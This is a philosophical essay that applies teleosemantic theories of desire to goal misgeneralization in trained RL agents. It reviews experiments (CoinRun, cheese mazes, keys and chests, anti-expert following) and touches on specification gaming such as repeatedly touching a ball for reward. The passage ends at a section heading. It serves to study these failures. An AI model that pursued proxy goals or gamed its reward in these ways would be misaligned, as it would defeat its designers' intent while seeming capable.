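# Teleosemantic accounts of desire and the content of goals learned in training

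## Desires, functions and training: the basic ideas

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about why a mental state is about one thing and not another. According to these theories, what a state represents depends on the function for which a past process of selection preserved that state or the mechanism behind it. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and others developed the idea in the 1980s. On this view, a desire is for the outcome whose production explains why desires of that kind exist.

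Software agents that learn by trial and error raise the same question in a more manageable form. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. The agent became good at the game, but did it come to want the coin or the right-hand end of the level?

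When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. This could mean that the agent wanted to reach the end rather than get the coin. It could also mean that the agent wanted the coin but failed to recognise it, as a person might walk past something she wants. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent like this one might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. To choose between these readings, we need an account of what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another.

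### What it is for a desire to have content

A desire's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it, much as a belief's truth condition is what would make the belief true. For someone who wants tea, the condition is that she has tea. For the coin agent, the two obvious candidates are "the agent touches the coin" and "the agent reaches the right-hand end", which came true together in training.

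A belief and a desire can share a condition, as when one person believes that it will rain tomorrow and another wants it to. Philosophers say that the two differ in direction of fit, and the standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it by changing what he wrote. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, retells the story with a single list of groceries that can serve as either a shopping list or an inventory. In her terms, desires are directive, like the shopping list, and beliefs are descriptive, like the inventory.

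Michael Smith tried to turn this picture into a definition using causal tendencies. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and to dispose its owner to bring p about. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with the case of a driver who seems to see puddles on a hot, dry road. She is used to the illusion and continues to believe that the road is dry. The perception would remove her belief only if she took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition is circular. They also describe a fair-weather fan whose desire that her team win disappears once the team starts losing. Anscombe's shopping list still works as an illustration, but these cases suggest that something other than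 Smith's tendencies has to explain why a state counts as directive. Teleosemantics explains it by the state's function.

A theory of content must also allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief were about whatever causes beliefs of that type, its content would be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would not be mistaken. No belief could then be false, because whatever caused it would be part of its content.

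The corresponding problem for desires is that they often go unfulfilled. Millikan remarks that perhaps the overwhelming majority of our desires are never fulfilled, and that some cannot be. People have wanted to square the circle, which is impossible. They also want it to rain tomorrow, which is possible but which wanting cannot normally help bring about. These desires still have definite contents.

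A prior question is also whether a given state represents anything at all. Someone could doubt that the coin agent has desires while agreeing that, if it has any, they must be for something in particular. The two questions are easy to confuse, and the literature on teleosemantics has tended to concentrate on which content a state has and neglect what makes it a representation.

### Why a desire is not for whatever it causes

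The object of a desire can't simply be whatever results the desire produces, as Papineau argues in his chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. The results of acting on any desire include both its real object and consequences that nobody intended. If all of them counted, the object of every desire would be a long disjunction of the thing wanted and its side effects. Someone who boils a kettle because she wants tea also steams up the kitchen window, which she did not want. The coin agent's successful runs likewise had many effects. The character jumped over obstacles, stopped beside a wall, touched a coin and ended the episode.

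Theories that define desire by dispositions rather than actual results still face counterexamples. On the simplest such theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records the objection that a woman with a stutter would then desire to stutter. On a more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways one believes are likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief itself makes him serve that way, although he does not want to double fault.

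A distinction seems to be missing between what a state happens to bring about and what it is there to bring about. The player's belief causes the double fault, but causing double faults is not the purpose of such a belief. Papineau therefore proposes that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. This proposal needs a notion of purpose that does not depend on what anyone intends or wants, because otherwise it would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

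### Functions as selected effects

A beating heart regularly circulates blood and makes a noise, but only circulating blood is its function. Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, takes up this contrast from Carl Hempel. The selected-effects account, also called the etiological account, explains the difference by history. Hearts still exist partly because they circulated blood in ancestral animals, not because they made a noise. In general, a thing's function is the effect of earlier things of its type that explains why the type still exists. Karen Neander gives a more exact version for physiology, on which a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype responsible for the part.

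A function in this sense depends on history, so a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning.

A thing can also have a function that it performs only rarely. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which is triggered whenever an object comes too close to the eye. Most of these blinks achieve nothing, and only a few keep out a piece of grit. Keeping things out of the eye is still the reflex's function, because those few occasions made the reflex worth having. In a different essay, *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) points out that every blink also briefly disentangles the eyelashes from the eyebrows. This happens far more reliably than keeping out sand, but it is not a function of the reflex. How often an effect occurs is therefore a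 poor guide to what something is for. Desires that mostly go unfulfilled can fit the same pattern, provided that the desire-forming machinery persisted because some desires were fulfilled.

Processes other than evolution can also supply a history of this kind. Papineau allows selection within a single life, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar and now presses it in order to get food. Millikan imagines that someone conditions her blinking by smiling at her each time she blinks. Her blinks then acquire a new biological purpose, which is to produce smiles, but she does not think of smiles when she blinks, consciously or unconsciously. In her view, learning of this sort gives behaviour a purpose without giving the animal a representation of that purpose, and only a represented purpose is an intention or a desire. The smile example closely resembles the way engineers train agents, so if she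 is right, showing that training gave the coin agent's running a purpose would not be enough to show that the agent has a desire.

Most defenders of teleosemantics accept the selected-effects account of function, but Cummins and others identify a part's function with its contribution to some complex activity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. Critics reply that this makes it hard to say what a malfunction is. In response, some philosophers treat malfunction as a departure from what is statistically typical. The eyeblink reflex seems to be a problem for this view, because the typical blink does nothing useful.

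### How reinforcement learning shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training an agent to make a series of decisions. In the usual set-up (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The coin agent observed the pixels of the game screen, and its actions were moves in the game.

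The user also writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. In CoinRun, touching the coin yields 10 and everything else yields 0. The total reward over an episode, which is one run through a level, is called the return.

The coin agent's policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means changing the weights so that returns go up. In the simplest method of the policy-gradient type, known as REINFORCE, the computer lets the agent play an episode and then works out, for each action the agent took, which small change in the weights would have made that action more probable. It adds those changes together and scales the total by the return:

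change in θ = α × G × Σ ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here θ stands for the weights, π for the probability that the policy gives to an action, G for the return and α for the step size. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the overall effect is that actions that led to high returns become more probable and actions that led to low returns become less so. Langosco and colleagues used a more elaborate related method, Proximal Policy Optimization.

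When the agent reaches the coin, the return is 10, and the simple formula makes every action in that episode somewhat more probable, including any pointless jumps. Over many episodes, the effect on pointless jumps tends to average out, because they occur in failures about as often as in successes, but the effect on moving right remains. The formula uses observations, actions and the return, none of which is labelled "coin" or "right-hand end". In training, the return was 10 on exactly those episodes that ended at both the coin and the right-hand end.

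An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets while its weights are still changing. Deployment is the use of the agent afterwards, typically with its weights frozen and possibly in situations unlike any in training. In the main coin experiment, the agent met coins in new places only after training, when reward was no longer correcting its behavior.

### Intention, reward and learned goal

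The word "goal" can refer to at least three things: the designers' intention for what the agent should do, the reward function they wrote, and the learned goal, which is whatever the trained agent pursues, if anything. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies and what the system actually does. But a learned goal is more than what the system does, because it is supposed to explain that behaviour and support predictions about situations the agent has not met.

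When designers write a reward badly, it can reinforce behaviour they did not intend. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball, and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies its objective as written without achieving the outcome its designers wanted.

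The coin agent's failure was different, because its reward was correct. The designers wanted it to get the coin, and it was rewarded only for doing so. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe failures of this kind, in which an agent trained with a correct reward remains competent in new situations but works towards an outcome its designers did not intend.

Much of the technical literature merges two of the three. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which is harmless where reward and intention agree, and contrast it with the "behavioral objective" that the agent appears to optimise. Murphy follows the textbook convention that the agent's goal is to maximise expected reward. He also reports the "reward hypothesis", that maximising expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes, and fairly comments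 that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Treating the convention as a description of what a trained agent wants would settle the coin case by stipulation.

Shah and colleagues are more cautious. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or "desires" to pursue it. By this test, the coin agent's behaviour in training was consistent with at least two goals. The test is enough to identify a failure once it has happened, but it leaves open whether the agent wanted one of those goals all along.

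The main positions on what would settle the matter are these:

- Millikan holds that a desire is for the outcome that explains its selection, and Millikan, in *Proper functions*, extends the same notion of function to learned behaviour and conscious intentions.
- She also argues that simple creatures may have only states that describe and direct at once, with no separate beliefs and desires.
- On consumer-based theories, which *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates with monkeys' alarm calls, content depends on the behaviour of whoever uses a signal.
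- Dretske ties content to what a state has the function of indicating, which shifts attention to the features an agent can detect.
- Papineau settles what desires are for first, by the results for which selection favoured them, and then explains beliefs by their part in getting desires fulfilled.
- Reward theories identify desiring something with the way a learning system treats it, whether as a reward when it arrives or, as Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes, as something the system predicts will be rewarding.
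- Behavioural accounts such as that of Shah and colleagues attribute whatever goals fit what the agent does, with no appeal to how it came to do it.
- Finally, the history of selection may fail to single out one goal, though Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, maintains that such indeterminacy is local and limited.

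## Experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment as one of a set to show that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. People had discussed the possibility online since at least 2016, but nobody had demonstrated it before in agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. The researchers adapted games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels, and normally trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They needed so many levels because an agent trained on only a few tends to memorise sequences of moves and then perform badly when anything changes.

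### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent trained on one reward earns little of it in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. If the agent instead gets stuck or wanders about, they call it a failure of capability generalization.

"Acting capably" is vague, so they also offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took. On the first explanation, the path came from something pursuing a goal. Its probability is then an average over the possible goals R, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand, η(R):

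p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

The second explanation is that the path came from a "device", a rule that maps observations to actions without any goal, and p_device(τ) is the corresponding average over such rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when its reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The researchers tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's former location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers proposed a plausible proxy goal and compared it with what the agent did.

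Shah and colleagues use a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. It adds the condition that the model must still have, in the new setting, the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well, though they call this account of capability provisional. If the coin sat on a ledge too high for any jump the agent had learned, for example, the agent would run past it and earn nothing. The earlier definition could count that as a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues would call it a lack of capability.

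### Coins, cheese and keys

A character that always runs right will sometimes hit a randomly placed coin by accident. To account for this in the coin tests, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

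The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

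In another version of the maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so it could not learn to seek a fixed position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward was the same either way.

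Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze, and their results cast doubt on the idea that this agent had learned to seek yellow objects. The original game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. This made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, which may have favoured the gem. After Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference, most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

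Their explanation is that the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green grid, where a green line looks much the same as the yellow line from training. On plain black backgrounds, about half of the agents that had a preference chose a red line over a green one and the rest chose the green, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. The explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the gem and the red line, and one agent preferred both lines to the gem.

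Agents do not always favour colour, either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents that trained on one object and then on another also continued to favour features of the first, even where the second did not share them. So we may not be able to predict what an agent will pursue from its latest round of training alone. Brown and Young used only one random seed per agent, which is a weakness given how much seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, although the many training variants partly make up for it.

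In the last of the original games, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

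### The actor and the critic

The algorithm behind these agents trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor's training relies on the critic's estimates. To compare what the two had learned in the coin game, Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

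They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. If it had been aiming for the place the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic's estimates fit the goal of being at the wall, while the actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right, and neither fits the goal of getting the coin.

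Retellings of the coin experiment can overlook this test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The agent did end up there in ordinary levels, but with the wall out of the way it ran past that location, so the location was probably not its goal.

### An agent that followed the wrong leader

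Shah and colleagues report a case of this failure in an agent designed for something else, which matters because critics could object that researchers built the games described above to produce it. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once the partner had gone. It received no reward for following as such, although its training included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was.

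The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. For contrast, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, whereas the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert ended up with a large negative score.

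Their language-model example involves Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking for the unknown values. Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This case fits less well than the others because Gopher learned from the examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and because asking a question before answering could just as well be a habit as a goal.

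More recent language-model experiments also need careful interpretation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid containing a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This resembles the collection of surplus keys in the earlier game, but the model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, so it was at most distracted. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models in which reinforcement learning on one set of questions reduced accuracy from 40% to zero when the same questions carried a different label. They accept that natural failures may look quite different.

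### How rare distinguishing cases can be

The obvious remedy is to include some training situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. In the coin game, the failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

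But an agent can learn the wrong goal even when training includes some evidence that distinguishes it from the right one. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to collect apples in a grid full of monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Only apples earned a reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time, so shields were nearly always useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

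Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few distinguishing levels may not help. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. On every other level, the best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy therefore loses nothing on those levels, and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level:

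average loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

Real training stops a little short of the best possible policy, say by up to ε. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy is within that margin and training may settle on it. The argument shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which policies are easiest to reach with that network and training algorithm.

To find out, they built three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table gives their results for ordinary training, along with the earlier coin result.

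| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which training favoured the intended goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin levels | Touch the coin | Reach the right-hand end | 2% (no smaller share tried) | Langosco and colleagues |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
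| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

There doesn't seem to be a single threshold. When the cheese was away from the corner in one training level out of a hundred, the mouse still learned to go to the corner, although a similar share was enough to separate the cheese from the dish. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish game.

The same researchers tested minimax-regret training as a way to make better use of rare cases. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture. In minimax-regret training, an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will supply more of those levels until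 the mouse stops running to the corner.

In the ideal case, this guarantees low regret. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and on any mixture of levels it might meet later. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it holds only if the reward is still correct on the unusual ones.

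In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method tested produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The strongest method, which also edited levels to make similar ones and used the exact best return for each level, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Outside small games, however, the best possible return is normally unknown. When the same method had to estimate it from the highest return achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. If training included no distinguishing levels, the method could still succeed, but only when its edits could create some.

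### From behaviour to content

These experiments are fairly strong evidence about behaviour. Separate groups have reproduced the coin and colour results, and the agents plainly kept their skills while missing what the reward was for. Their choices in new situations can also be quite orderly. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. It is much less clear how common the failure is outside the laboratory, since Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display it.

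Inferring the content of an agent's goal from its behaviour is harder, as one of the original maze agents shows. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a mouse trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so "it wants to go to the corner" describes its behaviour poorly. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close by, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

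The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one middle layer tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse to a spot they chose by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, though not to every part of the maze. These results make it less likely that the mouse walks away from the cheese because it has failed to detect it. Arghal and colleagues likewise argue that behavioural tests need to be combined with examining a model's internal representations.

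But even with a complete map of such channels, we would not know what they are for. A channel that tracks the cheese might describe where the cheese is, direct the mouse towards it, or do both. For the coin agent, we would also need to know whether the state that caused it to run was for reaching the coin, in which case the agent failed, or for moving right, in which case it succeeded.

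## Millikan: a desire is for the outcome that explains its selection

If Millikan is right, what the coin agent wanted depends on why training preserved the state that made it run. An obvious problem for her theory is that people constantly form desires nobody has had before, and these have no past outcomes to explain them. Much of the detail in her theory addresses this problem, which also matters for trained agents because they constantly encounter levels they have never seen.

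### Proper functions and Normal conditions

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways a thing can get what Millikan calls a proper function. A thing has a direct function, as hearts do, if it is a copy of earlier things whose effects explain why the copies exist. A thing can also have a derived function, which comes from the function of the device that produced it. The device's function is to bring about some effect, and it normally does so by making things of this kind.

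The definition does not refer to genes, and Millikan applies it to learned behaviour, customs, words and tools as well as to organs. In *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2014), she calls it a misunderstanding to think that all proper functions derive from genetic selection.

The theory also needs an account of the conditions under which things perform their functions. A mouse tends to run away from cats, but not under water or just after eating cyanide. Millikan again appeals to history, defining Normal conditions, with a capital N, as the ones we have to mention in explaining how things of this type performed their function when they did perform it. She argues that "normal" can't mean average. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and under average conditions the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. It can't mean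 ideal either, because the ideal conditions for a mouse include a world without cats.

Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* gives the heart as an example. The explanation of how hearts pump blood mentions their structure, the blood vessels and the electrical impulses that stimulate them, but it needn't mention where the impulses come from. A thing can also achieve its usual result without Normal conditions. Suppose a bright green chameleon is sitting on a brown log, and someone moves it to the grass out of pity. Its colour helped it escape predators, but not in the way that explains why chameleons change colour.

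### What makes a state a desire

Millikan applies these ideas first to the mechanisms that produce and use a mental state, and then to the state itself. A desire's producer is whatever forms it, and its consumers are the mechanisms that use it, which in humans draw inferences, make decisions and move the body. According to Millikan, a representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding its consumers to produce its satisfaction condition. She compares such representations to blueprints and holds that desires are directive in this sense.

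Beliefs work differently. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps someone stay dry in the Normal way only if an umbrella is there. The belief's truth condition is therefore that an umbrella is there, although the belief does nothing to put it there.

A representation needs more than a function, since hearts have functions and represent nothing. As Kingsbury explains, Millikan also requires a representation to belong to a system in which differences between states correspond to differences between conditions in the world. Millikan's usual example is the dance that a honeybee performs to send other bees to nectar. If the dance points in a different direction, the watching bees, its consumers, fly in a correspondingly different direction. Many rules could pair dances with places, but the only one that explains how the dances got earlier bees to nectar determines what a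 dance represents.

### How a new desire gets its function

Millikan uses the chameleon as a model for new desires. Suppose a chameleon settles on a surface with green and brown blotches unlike any that a chameleon has sat on before. Natural selection preserved the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in its skin because it made earlier chameleons match their surroundings, which hid them from predators. The mechanism has a relational function, which is to produce whatever pattern matches the background. On this surface, its function is therefore to produce green and brown blotches.

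The blotches are new, so they can't get a function from what earlier blotches did. But the mechanism produces them as a step towards hiding the chameleon, and they inherit the functions that step serves. They are therefore for hiding the chameleon, although no such pattern has ever hidden one. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, stresses that the later effect must come about through the earlier one. So even if the same mechanism makes colours that signal to other chameleons on other occasions, these blotches aren't for signalling.

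Justin Garson has complained that derived functions are a cumbersome addition to the theory. Roloff replies that they add nothing beyond the relational function and the situation, which seems right. Once we know what the background is and that the mechanism is for matching it, we know what the blotches are for.

Millikan thinks that a desire to climb Mount Everest backward gets its function in the same way. Selection preserved the mechanisms that form and use desires because they often enough formed desires that were beneficial to fulfil and then fulfilled them. What the mechanisms should bring about on a given occasion depends on the desire, just as the right skin pattern depends on the surface. Kingsbury supplies the rule that connects a desire to what would fulfil it. Desires are systematically related, so if we replace one concept in a desire with another, the state of affairs that would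 fulfil it changes correspondingly. People have fulfilled desires to climb things and desires to walk backward, and the rule that explains those successes also covers the desire to climb Everest backward.

Climbing Everest backward would probably not benefit anyone, so the mechanism that formed the desire to do it has arguably done its job badly. The desire still has content. Roloff points out that Millikan allows a product to have derived functions as long as it came about in a way that approximates the Normal one "in some undefined degree". The vagueness is a weakness, but some tolerance for departures from the Normal way is necessary, because otherwise a false belief would not count as a belief.

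A desire can have its fulfilment as its function even if it is hardly ever fulfilled. This is because the machinery for using desires, like the eyeblink reflex, had to succeed only often enough to persist. The desire for rain is slightly different, since wanting rain has presumably never produced any. It gets its content from the rule that pairs desires with states of affairs, which also covers desires that have never helped to fulfil themselves. The desire to square the circle is harder to explain, because no possible state of affairs exists for the rule to pair with it.

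### Wanting something sweet

Kingsbury contrasts Millikan's theory with a simpler one. On the simpler theory, a desire is for the state of affairs it has the function of bringing about, and it has that function because of what earlier desires of the same type did. Millikan agrees that a desire has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment. But the simpler theory gives no content to new desires or to the desire that it stop raining, and it gives too many contents to other desires.

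Kingsbury illustrates the last problem with an example of David Papineau's. When our ancestors wanted something sweet, they ate sweet things and so took in sugar, which raised their blood sugar, gave them energy, and eventually helped them pass on their genes. All of these effects seem to be functions of the desire. The sweet taste itself looks like a by-product, because the benefit came from the sugar. Yet sugarless candy satisfies the desire for something sweet.

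Kingsbury's solution is to look at the desire's consumers, the mechanisms that use it as a representation. The digestive system benefits from the sugar but isn't one of them. The consumers combine the desire with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it, and then make her open the drawer where she keeps the chocolate. The content of the desire is what these mechanisms are supposed to bring about by using it.

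Jerry Fodor suspects that Millikan reaches such answers circularly, by first looking at what the desire is for and then calling that its function. Kingsbury answers this charge by saying that the desire's function is to bring about some state of affairs, whether or not anyone can identify it. We usually identify it by asking what the person wants, but that is only how we find out what the function is. Biologists also have to guess at functions from what things do now.

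The appeal to consumers is less convincing. It rules out energy and reproduction fairly well, since the decision-making mechanisms don't use beliefs about those when they send a person to the drawer. But it favors sweetness over sugar only if the beliefs that guide the person are about sweetness, and on Millikan's theory the content of beliefs depends partly on their role in fulfilling desires. If sweet things and sugary things always coincided, we need some further reason to say that the beliefs were about one rather than the other.

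### Lineage, producer and consumer in a trained network

Training supplies most of what Millikan's theory requires. The series of weight settings from the start of training to the end corresponds to a lineage, since each setting is a near-copy of the one before. Producers and consumers are harder to locate, because engineers don't build a network with parts for these jobs. One natural proposal is that earlier layers are the producers, which form internal states from the pixels, and later layers are the consumers, which use those states to choose moves. In the maze-running mouse, the earlier layers would produce the channels that tracked the cheese. The later layers would consume them, since they often sent the mouse somewhere else when researchers changed a single number in those channels.

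At the start of training, the later layers don't have the function of using anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics presupposes an organised use of internal states and doesn't explain how that organisation arises. So on Millikan's theory, a network with random weights has no desires, however it behaves. If it acquires desires, it does so as training shapes the producers and consumers together, and there is probably no precise moment when this happens.

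The outcomes that explain the coin agent's final weights are the ones that earned reward. Once the weights have functions, the states they produce on an unfamiliar level can have derived functions, as the chameleon's blotches do.

| | Chameleon | Human desire | Coin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the history | The mechanism that rearranges pigment | The mechanisms that form and use desires | The trained weights |
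| What it responds to | The surface under the animal | The person's situation | The pixels of the current level |
| The new state | Green and brown blotches | A desire to climb Everest backward | The network's internal state on a new level |
| What the state is for | Hiding the animal | Climbing Everest backward | Touching the coin, or reaching the right-hand end |

The last entry gives two answers because the coin and the right-hand end always went together. Suppose a chameleon's ancestors had only sat on green leaves. Every time the mechanism worked, it both matched the leaf and turned the skin green, so we could not tell from its successes alone which of the two it was for. The structure of the mechanism might help, since a Normal explanation begins with structure. Skin that responds to the colour of the leaf hides the animal differently from skin that turns green regardless. For the coin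 agent, we would similarly ask whether the coin's position on the screen guided its successful runs.

The agent's functions might instead come from the people who trained it. On Millikan's theory, tools have proper functions, and engineers made this network for a purpose. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources of an AI system's functions, without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the system and its human users taken together. If the designers' intentions determine the functions, the coin agent's states are for getting the coin. But that would be true whatever the agent had learned, so it would be little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

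Cappelen and Dever give a related reason for caution. Suppose a financial adviser is good at approving loans that improve a bank's finances, as the bank asked him to do. If the bank asks what he looks for in an application and he says "loans that will improve your finances", he is holding something back. He looks for some other feature because it serves that goal. Similarly, the purpose of training might explain why a network pursues something other than that purpose.

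### Whether gradient descent is selection

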